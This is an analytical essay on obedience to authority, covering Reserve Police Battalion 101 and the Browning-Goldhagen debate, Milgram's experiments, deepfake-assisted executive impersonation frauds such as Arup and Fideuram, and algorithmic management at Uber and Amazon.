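Summers said afterwards that she had believed she was doing "the right thing". The caller had persuaded her that he was a policeman, and she inferred from this that the search was right. When she learned that the store manager had been asleep, she realized that she had been tricked, although nothing about the search itself had changed. If she had endorsed the search on its merits, the caller's identity would not have mattered.

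### Small requests and grave ones

A passer-by who obeys Bickman's guard loses ten cents, and may prefer that to the time and embarrassment of arguing with him. Nobody gets hurt, and the order may be a good idea. A manager who strip-searches an employee on a false policeman's orders harms someone who is pleading with her to stop. The high obedience rates in the street experiments are therefore no guide to how many managers would obey such a caller.

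In a television test for ABC News' *Would You Defer to an Authority Figure?* (2009), a bounty hunter in a leather jacket and baseball cap told shoppers at a New Jersey market that he was pursuing a woman who had taken her baby in a custody dispute. Both the woman and the story were fake. Only five of the 22 shoppers refused outright. One woman found out the supposed fugitive's name for him and then took the fugitive's wallet. A man left his dinner and followed the fugitive around the car park for more than 15 minutes, taking directions by walkie-talkie, but he would not take the baby.

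The programme had no comparison group, and the story about the baby gave shoppers a reason to help that had nothing to do with the man's title. Producers also tend to broadcast the most striking scenes. But as far as anyone can tell, the man with the walkie-talkie still believed the bounty hunter was genuine when he refused to take the baby. He apparently thought the instruction went too far, no matter who gave it.

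Bickman and Bushman each measured obedience to a single order that took seconds to carry out, so they could not observe when people refuse to go further, or whether a uniform changes that point. Testing this would require someone to dress as a guard and as a milkman and ask managers to search their employees, which no ethics board would allow. The effect of a sign of authority is therefore known only for minor requests. The evidence on serious ones comes from court files, mostly about restaurants where somebody obeyed.

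## Reserve Police Battalion 101

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men that shot Jews in occupied Poland, or sent them to their deaths, in 1942 and 1943. Court files are the main source on the unit. Before the first massacre, the commander offered to excuse some of the men, and hardly anyone accepted. Historians disagree about whether the rest were following an order they disliked or doing something they thought was right.

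### The massacre at Józefów

During the war, the Order Police, Nazi Germany's uniformed police, drafted reservists whom the army considered too old for the front. Reserve Police Battalion 101 took most of its men from Hamburg and the surrounding area. The American historian Christopher Browning gives their average age as 39 in *One Day in Jozefow* (1991). More than 60% were working class, many of them dockers and lorry drivers, and most of the others were salesmen or clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before it came to power, and Hamburg was one of the German cities where it had least support. Browning found no sign that anyone had selected them as likely killers.

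In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up about 1,800 Jews in the village of Józefów. It was to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a career policeman of 53 whom the men called "Papa Trapp". When he told his officers of the orders the day before the round-up, a reserve lieutenant who owned a timber business said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. Trapp's adjutant let the lieutenant escort the labourers instead.

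At daybreak on 13 July, the men gathered around Trapp. In tears, he told them that he did not like these orders but that they came from above. He said it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others came forward and handed in their rifles.

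Fewer than 3% of the battalion accepted Trapp's offer to be excused from the shooting, although he had addressed it only to the older men, and they had only moments to decide in front of everyone they served with. More men got out of the shooting later in the day, usually by speaking quietly to a superior. A first sergeant reassigned several who approached him, although their captain had turned others down. One man told his lieutenant that he was "very weak", and the lieutenant released him. A few stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. But when a sergeant repeated Trapp's offer to his whole group, nobody accepted.

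Others started shooting and then stopped. In one company, each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill. A man in another company stopped after shooting an old woman, and another stopped after learning that he had been assigned a mother and daughter from the German city of Kassel. Some deliberately fired past their victims. Most of the shooters continued until dusk, helped by vodka, and lost count of how many people they had killed.

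### The killings that followed

After Józefów, the battalion moved north and spent more of its time forcing Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war usually did the most brutal part of this work. The policemen also searched the forests for Jews who had escaped, and shot those they found. Decades later, they still spoke of Józefów with horror, but described the deportations as if they had hardly been involved. A typical remark was "I was only in the police cordon there."

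The battalion took part in shooting more than 38,000 Jews and deported another 45,000 between July 1942 and November 1943, according to Browning's count, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* repeats. Most of the shootings took place over two days in November 1943 at the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps, where, according to Browning, the Security Police supplied the shooters.

Browning (2024) estimates in *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not kill. He describes a core of increasingly enthusiastic killers, a larger group who shot when assigned to but did not volunteer, and a small group who refused or avoided shooting. The percentages come from scattered testimony, not from a roll of the battalion. They are several times the share who stepped out in front of Trapp, so counting refusals only on that first morning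 would have missed most of the men who did not kill.

### The consequences of refusing

After the war, defendants regularly said that refusing to shoot would have meant a concentration camp or death. Browning reports that in 45 years and hundreds of trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to such a punishment. *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*, a 1995 Deseret News report, quotes the historian David Kitterman, who had found 135 cases of individuals or groups refusing to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war. None of those who refused died for it.

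Kitterman could count only refusals that left some record, and a commander who quietly shot a man for disobeying might have left none. But defence lawyers had a strong reason to look for such a case, because a single one would have been enough for their argument.

Men could also have wrongly believed that refusing was dangerous, and some officers in other units did make threats. Trapp's offer made that belief hard to sustain in Battalion 101. The lieutenant who had objected at Józefów, whom Browning calls Buchmann, said he would take no part in further actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Trapp protected him, and the police later recalled him to Hamburg and promoted him. But he once led his men to a killing on the orders of the local Security Police while Trapp was away.

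Ordinary policemen who refused to shoot faced minor penalties. One got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers left him out of the firing squads because they considered him "no man". A vengeful officer assigned another man to a squad because the man had not yet shot anyone. These penalties were far too mild to explain why hundreds of men shot women and children.

A policeman could refuse to shoot, but Browning notes that men in killing units who encouraged others not to shoot faced courts-martial for defeatism and undermining morale. The regime apparently tolerated an individual who said he was too weak, because his refusal did not challenge the order.

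In October 1941, three army company commanders responded differently to the same instruction. Their battalion commander had ordered them to kill all the Jews in their areas. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*, one complied immediately and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then had his first sergeant carry out the shootings while he stayed in his office.

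### The interrogations as evidence

Prosecutors in Hamburg opened an investigation in 1962, and over the next decade interrogators questioned 210 former members of the battalion. Fourteen went on trial in 1967. Most were convicted, but only five received prison sentences, of five to eight years, which were reduced on appeal. Trapp was already dead, having been sentenced to death by a Polish court after the war for the shooting of 78 Poles.

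The men were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and they knew an honest answer could put them in prison. Many said they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it. A man who had shot people had good reason to exaggerate his disgust and no reason to admit that he had volunteered or hated Jews. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism. Browning wondered whether the men avoided the subject because it had not mattered or because it had mattered too much, and concluded that he could not tell from their silence.

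A few statements are harder to dismiss. One policeman told investigators that he remembered only some minor deportations. Two days later he returned without a summons to unburden his conscience, and described the shootings at Józefów. He said that after three shootings he had deliberately missed the fourth man, run into the woods and vomited.

### Browning's explanation

Browning combines several causes and gives the most weight to conformity. Trapp had excused individuals, but the battalion still had to kill the Jews of Józefów, so a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. He risked isolation in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. He also seemed to be reproaching the men who stayed, so most refusers said they were too weak to shoot rather than too good for it.

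Several of the policemen who shot gave similar reasons. One said he had not wanted his comrades to think he was a coward. Another admitted that he had been a coward for not refusing. Milgram observed that people would rather say they obeyed than that they conformed, because only obedience seems to relieve them of responsibility. Browning infers that conformity probably mattered even more than the policemen acknowledged.

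Careers mattered too, though the best evidence for this comes from men who did not shoot. Buchmann said he could ignore promotion because he had a prosperous business at home, and a self-employed craftsman gave the same explanation. By contrast, one captain hid his severe stomach cramps in the hope of keeping his command. Browning thinks the killings at least partly caused the cramps.

The men also grew used to killing. Almost none had fired a weapon in combat before July 1942, so earlier fighting had not hardened them. Those who shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier, and some who had been horrified came to volunteer casually.

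Trapp was a weak superior who wept and complained about his orders, but he invoked the authority of a distant and powerful leadership. His offer concerned only who would do the shooting, not whether the Jews of Józefów should die. Not even Buchmann seems to have tried to stop the massacre.

### Goldhagen's explanation

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen worked on the same interrogations and published his answer, *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, in 1996. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) records the dispute as the participants argued it at the Holocaust museum in Washington that April. Goldhagen agreed with Browning that the killers were ordinary Germans and that nobody had forced them to kill, but he thought they did it because they believed it was right. German culture, he argued, had long treated Jews as a powerful and malevolent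 enemy whom the nation had to eliminate, and the Nazi state only had to put that belief to use.

Goldhagen's best evidence is behaviour that no order required. One member of the battalion testified that there were always enough volunteers for the execution squads, and that at times "so many volunteered that some had to be left behind." Policemen photographed the killings, hung up the pictures and ordered copies, which people who killed reluctantly, because their superiors expected it, would not usually do. Guards in many places beat and humiliated Jews when doing so served no purpose.

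His most striking case involves camp guards rather than police. In the last weeks of the war, guards marched about 580 Jewish women and 600 other female prisoners away from the Helmbrechts camp. On the second day, an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the Jewish women and none of the other prisoners. Obedience can't explain these killings, because the guards were defying an order from Himmler's own staff.

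Goldhagen also disputed Browning's use of conformity to explain the killing. He argued that if most of the men had thought the massacre wrong, peer pressure would not have made them take part. The men feared being called cowards by their comrades, not being called friends of the Jews, and Goldhagen took this as a sign that the whole unit accepted the killing as just.

### Browning's replies

Browning answered that the policemen may hardly have been thinking about whether the killing was just. One man whom Goldhagen considered honest said that he had expected to manage the task, and that the Jews would not have escaped even if he had stepped out. He was concerned with how he would perform. A group can therefore pressure its members even if none of them has decided that the act is right.

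To avoid relying on perpetrators' accounts, Browning used the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and spent eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belarus. Three of its 13 policemen never joined the expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them. Others killed with enthusiasm. Rufeisen had the impression that the men regarded fighting partisans as a proper military task but killing Jews as something dirty that they would rather not discuss. This is good evidence that zeal was not uniform, though it comes from one small post.

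Browning also points out that Battalion 101 included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture. One German witness said that they were present at every action after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that described every small act of resistance to the Germans but did not mention Jews. Browning suspects that if they had refused to shoot, they would have boasted about it. The comparison is ingenious, but it relies on one witness and on what two memoirs left out, and it doesn't show how willingly the Luxembourgers killed.

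The battalion killed Poles as well. In January 1943, some of the men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed the 12 to 15 elderly people, mostly women, who had not fled. They then burned the village and returned to the cinema. Killing Poles in reprisal did not require a special hatred of Jews. These reprisals were also far more limited than the battalion's killing of Jews, whom it set out to kill without exception.

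Browning's most serious objection was to Goldhagen's method of excluding any testimony in which a perpetrator excused himself, unless other evidence confirmed it. This rule would have excluded the account of the policeman who came back to describe vomiting in the woods. Removing most statements of reluctance inevitably makes the men look eager. But accepting such statements too readily would make the men look more reluctant than they were, and no rule for sorting them can avoid both errors.

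German historians attacked Goldhagen as well. Yad Vashem's *German Historians versus Goldhagen* reports that Eberhard Jäckel accused him of coming close to "biological collectivism". This seems unfair, since Goldhagen said explicitly that he was describing a culture and that it had changed since the war. His claim that the killers represented Germans in general is easier to challenge. Even if the men were typical when the state drafted them, the acts they testified about came after months in a killing unit.

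Browning continued the argument in an afterword to later editions of *Ordinary Men*. Illinois State University reports that in a lecture years later he still attributed the men's transformation to group dynamics.

Goldhagen's explanation fits the volunteers and the photographs better than it fits the first morning at Józefów, when most of the men were visibly distressed. Browning's explanation fits that morning and the men who slipped away, but it accounts less well for cruelty that nobody had asked for. The men's beliefs may also have changed. A man who has shot dozens of people has a strong incentive to decide that they deserved it, so even if he believed this in November, he may not have believed it in July.

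Goldhagen and Browning differ on the role of persuasion, but neither makes the killing depend on Trapp's skill at it. On Goldhagen's account, the men had been persuaded long before Trapp spoke, and he merely told them when to act. On Browning's account, Trapp could get most of his men to kill even though he said he disliked the order and offered little argument for it beyond a remark about bombing.

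### Comradeship and ideology

The policemen's basic training included a month of Nazi "ideological education", and officers were supposed to hold weekly sessions. Browning read about two hundred issues of the circulars written for these sessions and found only two items devoted entirely to Jews, one of them exceptionally dull. The most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, after the battalion had killed or deported most of the Jews in its area. The surviving material contains no instruction to kill unarmed women and children, although it does include guidelines for killing suspected partisans without mercy. Browning concludes that years of propaganda had led many of the men to despise Jews but had not prepared them for the massacre at Józefów.

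Later historians have given ideology more weight while still counting the group's influence as part of the explanation. Edward Westermann argues that the SS and police leadership spent years building a militarized culture in which killing supposed racial enemies became part of a policeman's duty. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Order Police Battalion 101* likewise describes how the Nazis remade the police during the 1930s and indoctrinated wartime reservists. Thomas Kühne argues that committing crimes together strengthened the sense of belonging among men in German units.

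These findings narrow the gap between Browning and Goldhagen. Peer pressure explains why a man does what his comrades expect, but not why they expect him to shoot children. Ideology can explain that expectation, even among men who never thought much about ideology. Engaged followership would also combine peer pressure and ideology, though few men seem to have felt much enthusiasm for the authorities' purpose at Józefów.

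### Comparison with Milgram's laboratory

The battalion's behavior matched some of Milgram's findings. His participants obeyed less when they had to touch the learner, and many policemen gave up once they had to shoot people at close range. When the experimenter left the room, participants secretly gave weaker shocks, and policemen on patrol spared people when no zealous colleague was there to report them. Almost all participants stayed to the end when someone else worked the switch, and the policemen similarly felt little responsibility for people who died at Treblinka.

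Milgram acknowledged important differences. He had assured his participants that the shocks would do no lasting damage, whereas the policemen knew they were killing people. Unlike his participants, the policemen had also been taught for years to despise their victims. His sessions lasted about an hour, while the battalion's killings went on for 16 months. That gave the policemen time to get used to killing, but also many opportunities to decide not to do it again.

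Trapp openly disliked his orders, but he never told his men to stop. His case differs from the condition in which one experimenter told participants to continue, the other told them to stop, and nearly everyone stopped. Trapp spent the day in the village, weeping and insisting that orders were orders, while his sergeants supervised the shooting.

The comparison with the laboratory is weakest on the influence of comrades. Milgram ran an experiment in which two accomplices and a real participant each proposed a shock level, and the experimenter used the lowest. The accomplices always went first and raised their proposals each time. People choosing alone had kept the shocks mild, but participants in this experiment went, on average, about halfway along with the accomplices. However, they had only just met the accomplices and would never have to live with them. Browning points out that reproducing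 Józefów would require a well-liked experimenter who wept and invited participants to leave while their real comrades stayed at the switches.

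## Employees who paid money to impersonated executives

Unlike the men of Battalion 101, employees who fall for business email compromise do not know who is giving them orders or what those orders will do. In this type of fraud, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or adviser and instructs an employee to send money or data. Criminals once did this almost entirely by email, but some now also telephone or appear on video using deepfakes, AI-generated audio or video that imitates a real person.

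Suppose the clerk who fills binders gets an email that appears to come from the head of finance, telling her to pay a supplier she has never heard of. She has no opinion on whether the company should pay, and the email contains no argument for paying. She pays because she thinks he asked her to, which is also why she fills binders. If a stranger wrote the email, he had to deceive her about who he was, but he didn't have to convince her that the payment was a good idea.

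### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Of the internet crimes reported to the FBI, only investment fraud caused larger total losses. Some articles pair the $3.05 billion with 21,442 complaints, which is the 2024 count.

Not all of this money went to false bosses. In one of the FBI's examples, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that appeared to come from the title company, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The buyer already intended to pay for the property, so the email misled them only about which account to use. The FBI does not say how many complaints involved a supposed superior, and the total leaves out losses that companies did not report. It therefore gives only a rough idea of how much people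 lose by obeying someone they take for their boss.

Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, accounting for about $30 million, or 1% of the losses. This is probably an undercount, because it depends on what victims noticed and reported. A fluent email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and someone fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that software produced it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI was involved, and the same is probably true here. But a victim might also blame a deepfake because that is less embarrassing than trusting an ordinary email. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, about 90% of the money would have gone to criminals who did not use AI.

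Losses have not grown much as voice cloning has spread. They were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024, and about 3% above the 2023 level in 2025. Companies may have improved their checks over the same period, which would hide some of the effect of voice cloning. Still, in most cases a name and a plausible request seem to have been enough to get employees to pay.

### Arup in Hong Kong

The best-known deepfake payment fraud took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made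 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The Arup employee was rightly suspicious at first, but seeing familiar faces on the video call eased the suspicion. Familiar faces are evidence about who is speaking, but not about whether a payment makes sense. The colleagues on the call also raised no objection. In Rank and Jacobson's hospital study, nurses who could consult colleagues almost always checked the doctor's order. The Arup employee seemed to have colleagues present too, but they were part of the fraud.

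### Fideuram

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives an account based on two unnamed sources. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction, and a caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers. The bank sent about €95 million, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

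*La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026) adds details from a report in another Italian newspaper, Corriere della Sera. The false Messina said that, for technical reasons, the payments had to go through Fideuram's treasury. Molesini knew the lawyer and recognized his voice, which the criminals had cloned. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and accounts to pay. The finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions.

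Fideuram's internal controls flagged the problem only after the money had gone. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors in Milan traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing, although the published figures do not quite add up, since €95 million less €53 million leaves €42 million. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Both banks declined to comment to Reuters.

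Molesini chaired a bank that manages about €450 billion, so he was unlikely to be afraid of asking questions, but the message appeared to come from the head of the group that owned his bank. In these accounts, the criminals used AI to imitate the lawyer but impersonated the chief executive only by text message. Molesini apparently needed less proof of identity from the supposed chief executive than from the lower-ranking lawyer who backed him up.

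According to il Giornale, the cloned voice makes this fraud more advanced than earlier ones against Italian companies, including thefts of €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont and €5.5 million from the betting company Sisal. Fideuram lost more than either company, but the voice may not be the reason, because a bank has far more money to send.

In 2025, criminals imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister and got the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, supposedly to free two hostages in the Middle East. Moratti did not work for the minister and may well have thought freeing hostages was worth the money whoever was asking. Persuasion therefore explains more of his decision than of the transfers at Fideuram, where nobody needed to care about the overseas deal for its own sake.

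### The scheme charged in New York

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, of taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. Police arrested all three in Spain and Britain between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that no court has decided whether the allegations are true and that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

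Prosecutors announced the case in the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's term. The indictment uses the term "artificial intelligence", as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, and describes the imitation of voices and faces.

The Associated Press story *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026) summarizes allegations that a group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. In the alleged scheme, an employee, often in accounting, received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call might follow, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive referred the employee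 to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who said where to send the money.

*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) quotes the US attorney, Jamie McDonald, as saying the indicted men had deceived "corporate executives". But Brinsa, who read the indictment, describes the usual targets as accounting staff authorized to approve a large wire transfer. They make good targets because they control a lot of money but are used to moving it on someone else's instructions.

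Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the six losses that prosecutors itemized. They range from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a financial technology company in Britain, and include money from two hospital systems. Together they come to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total.

These figures allow a rough guess at how often the approach worked. The six losses average $5.3 million. If the others were similar, about 24 companies paid, out of at least 2,000 that the group approached, a success rate of about 1%. If the average loss was only $1 million, the rate would still be no more than about 6%. A criminal who can approach thousands of companies can profit from a rate this low. Both estimates are far below the obedience rates in Milgram's laboratory and on Hofling's wards, but many of the employees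 may never have opened the email or spoken to anyone. Nobody knows how many employees refused after hearing what they took to be their chief executive's voice.

In October 2024 an employee at a large New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The sender told the employee to contact a lawyer, who was also an impostor. The employee authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). Brinsa notes that the indictment does not explain why the department intervened. A month later, prosecutors say, the bank in Rhode Island lost the $2.7 million in the same way.

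### Rank, secrecy, urgency and a second voice

Accounts of this kind of fraud usually mention rank, a confirming voice, secrecy and urgency. The first two are prominent in all three cases, but secrecy and urgency are more prominent in some than in others.

| | Arup | Fideuram | New York scheme (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Chief financial officer | Chief executive of the parent bank | The company's chief executive |
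| Secrecy | A secret transaction | Not prominent | A nondisclosure agreement, and reasons not to tell colleagues |
| Urgency | Not prominent | An overseas deal that the group might lose | In New York, a call for the same day |
| Second voice | Several colleagues on a video call | A lawyer whom the chairman knew | A lawyer at a major firm |

The executive's apparent rank puts the instruction within the employee's zone of acceptance. Companies do buy other companies in secret, and someone in the finance department has to send the money, so a secret payment of several million dollars seems less extraordinary to the employee than to an outsider. The employee also expects the chief executive to know more about such a deal, and so has little basis for questioning it.

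Secrecy keeps the employee away from people who might notice that something is wrong. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script Soall allegedly used for his calls as a lawyer included language meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with other employees. Brinsa observes that even talking quietly to the person at the next desk would then feel like going around the chief executive. An employee who takes the order to keep quiet seriously can't check the order to pay without disobeying. Hofling's nurses, by contrast, could have asked for advice without breaking any instruction, though hardly any did.

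Urgency has a similar effect, because checking takes time. It also changes who would be blamed if something went wrong. If the clerk delayed a payment by a day and the company lost a deal, she would have to explain the delay to the head of finance. If she paid promptly on his instructions and the payment turned out to be a mistake, she could expect him to take the blame.

The second voice can make the employee feel that the request has already been checked. But it isn't an independent check if the first voice introduced it, as the false chief executives allegedly did by referring employees to the lawyer. In the hoax police calls, the caller did something similar by claiming to have the store manager on another line. Heaton, who works for a technology consultancy, thinks this confirmation mattered more than the quality of the fakes.

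A lawyer has no right to give the employee orders, but he adds another kind of authority because he seems qualified to say that the deal is genuine and lawful. In the New York scheme, the lawyer allegedly also gave the final payment instruction, relying on authority the supposed chief executive had given him.

None of this shows how much each feature contributes to a fraud's success. To find out, researchers would need to compare successful frauds with failed ones, but most failures leave no public record. Criminals do seem to think the second voice helps, since they take on the extra work of keeping up another identity, but they may be copying one another rather than learning from results.

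### False identity and real authority

All of these people were deceived about the facts, so a sceptic can say their behaviour has little to do with the kind of obedience Milgram studied. His participants believed they were giving shocks to a man who wanted to leave, and many of them thought it was wrong. The Arup employee thought the chief financial officer wanted to pay for a legitimate deal. If he had, paying would have been part of the job, and a company whose finance staff refused such requests could not do much business. On this view, the victims were mistaken about who was speaking but otherwise behaved sensibly.

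These cases are not evidence that people will act against their own judgement. The Arup employee came closest, as far as is known, but was only suspicious about who had sent the message. Once the video call seemed to confirm the sender's identity, the employee had no conflict left to overcome. The victims are more like those of Hofling's nurses who did not notice the overdose and so did something dangerous without realising it.

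But people can obey without going against their own judgement. They obey whenever they act on an instruction because of its source rather than its merits, as the victims did. The victims' beliefs about the deal, such as that it was confidential or needed money quickly, came from the same impostors, and nobody had given them the means to judge whether it was worth millions. If a customer had asked the Rhode Island bank to lend $2.7 million, its staff would presumably have wanted to see his accounts first.

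The objection also wrongly assumes that everyone who obeyed was obeying an impostor. At Fideuram, the chairman, Molesini, acted on a false identity, but his finance director received the instruction from Molesini himself, who sincerely wanted the money sent and would have said the same face to face. No test for cloned voices or forged messages would have found anything wrong with that order, because only the earlier instruction to Molesini was fake. Calling the person who gave an instruction is a common safeguard, but it would have helped here only if someone had also called the parent bank's chief executive.

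A false order can become a real one when a genuine superior believes it and passes it on. The criminals only had to convince Molesini, the bank's chairman, that they were Messina and his lawyer, which took a message, a cloned voice and some emails. Molesini then passed the order to the finance director on his own authority. It isn't known whether the finance director had doubts, or whether he asked about the deal and found Molesini's explanation reasonable. If he had doubts, raising them would have meant questioning the chairman.

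The operations department in New York was also dealing with a genuine colleague, since a real employee had authorized the $2.85 million. An automatic warning or a problem with the receiving account may have stopped the payment. But it may also have mattered that the department was processing a payment for someone in another part of the firm, whereas Fideuram's finance director was carrying out an order from the chairman.

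## Gig and warehouse workers managed by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. A warehouse worker may take hundreds of orders an hour from software without a manager looking at them first. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) trace the practice to food delivery and ride-hailing, and report that it has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

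A driver's compliance with the app may show only that she needs the money, because she may lose her income if she ignores it. Milgram's participants, by contrast, could leave and keep their fee.

### Uber, from the ride request to the blocked account

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) uses interviews and posts from drivers' online forums to describe how the ride-hailing company Uber directed its American drivers. A driver chose when to log in, but she had about 15 seconds to accept each request and could not see the passenger's destination, so she could not tell whether the trip would pay. Uber tracked how many requests she accepted and cancelled. Passengers rated her from one to five stars after each trip, and she could lose her account if her average fell below about 4.6. Uber has since begun showing many drivers the fare and destination in advance.

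Few of a ride-hailing app's instructions look like orders. The app offers a ride and suggests a route, and the driver learns from the consequences which offers and suggestions she can safely ignore.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over driver deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these suspensions, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to the French regulator CNIL's account of the case, *Automated decisions* (2026).

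Uber is appealing the fine. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that number doesn't measure how many drivers changed their behaviour to avoid losing their accounts, and a company seldom has to carry out a threat that works well.

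### Amazon, from the scan to the warning

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that give them instructions and record what they do, according to the law firm BCLP. A 2024 investigation of Amazon's warehouses by the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, describes three measures for people at computerized workstations: tasks per hour ("rate"), time per task ("takt time"), and time inactive ("unknown idle time" or "time off task").

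Workers told the committee that Amazon expected them to pick up to 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds. Those loading small packages into a sealing machine reported a rate of 600 an hour. Amazon denies having fixed quotas, though in 2020 it told members of Congress about its "target performance expectations", which the committee considers the same thing. The committee's majority was hostile to Amazon, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that the company accused the chairman of misleading the public. But hundreds of workers said that Amazon disciplined people who fell behind, which would make the targets quotas in practice.

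The French system shows how finely software can measure a working day. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* lists what a supervisor could see about each worker, including the time of every scan, the latest error and the number of items scanned in the past hour. Three indicators led to a court case:

- "Idle time" recorded any gap of more than ten minutes in scanning.
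- "Latency time" recorded inactivity just before and after breaks, when a worker could most easily take a few extra minutes.
- "Stow machine gun" flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, which might mean that the worker was making mistakes.

The French regulator fined Amazon €32 million in 2023. According to PPC Land, France's highest administrative court two years later allowed all three indicators Amazon used to monitor warehouse workers and cut the fine to €15 million, which was mainly for storing the data too long. SecurityWeek reports that Amazon had meanwhile said it would raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and switch off the speed signal.

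The clearest evidence of automatic dismissal comes from a letter that the journalist Colin Lecher published in The Verge in 2019. In it, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system.

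### How many people software manages

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on the definition and on who is surveyed. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. A firm counted as using algorithmic management if it used at least one of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The tools did not have to involve AI, so an ordinary shift-scheduling program was enough.

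Surveys of workers give lower figures. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, defines algorithmic management as the use of programmed procedures to coordinate labour in an organization. Its sample was 70,316 people, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports on a separate 2024 survey, which counted people whose work a computer program decided or monitored to "a large or some extent".

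| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers, about their firms | At least one tool: 90% in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 40% in Japan |
| Joint Research Centre | People in all EU countries, about their own work | Software sets schedules for 24% and allocates tasks to 21% |
| Eurofound | Workers in the EU, about their own work | A program allocates tasks to 16%, monitors 17% and sets the hours of 10% |

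A large firm may use software to schedule only one department, so the managers' figures can be right even if most employees are unaffected. Workers may also not know that a program drew up their rota. The two worker surveys are the better guide to how many people take instructions from software, and they suggest about one in five or six do.

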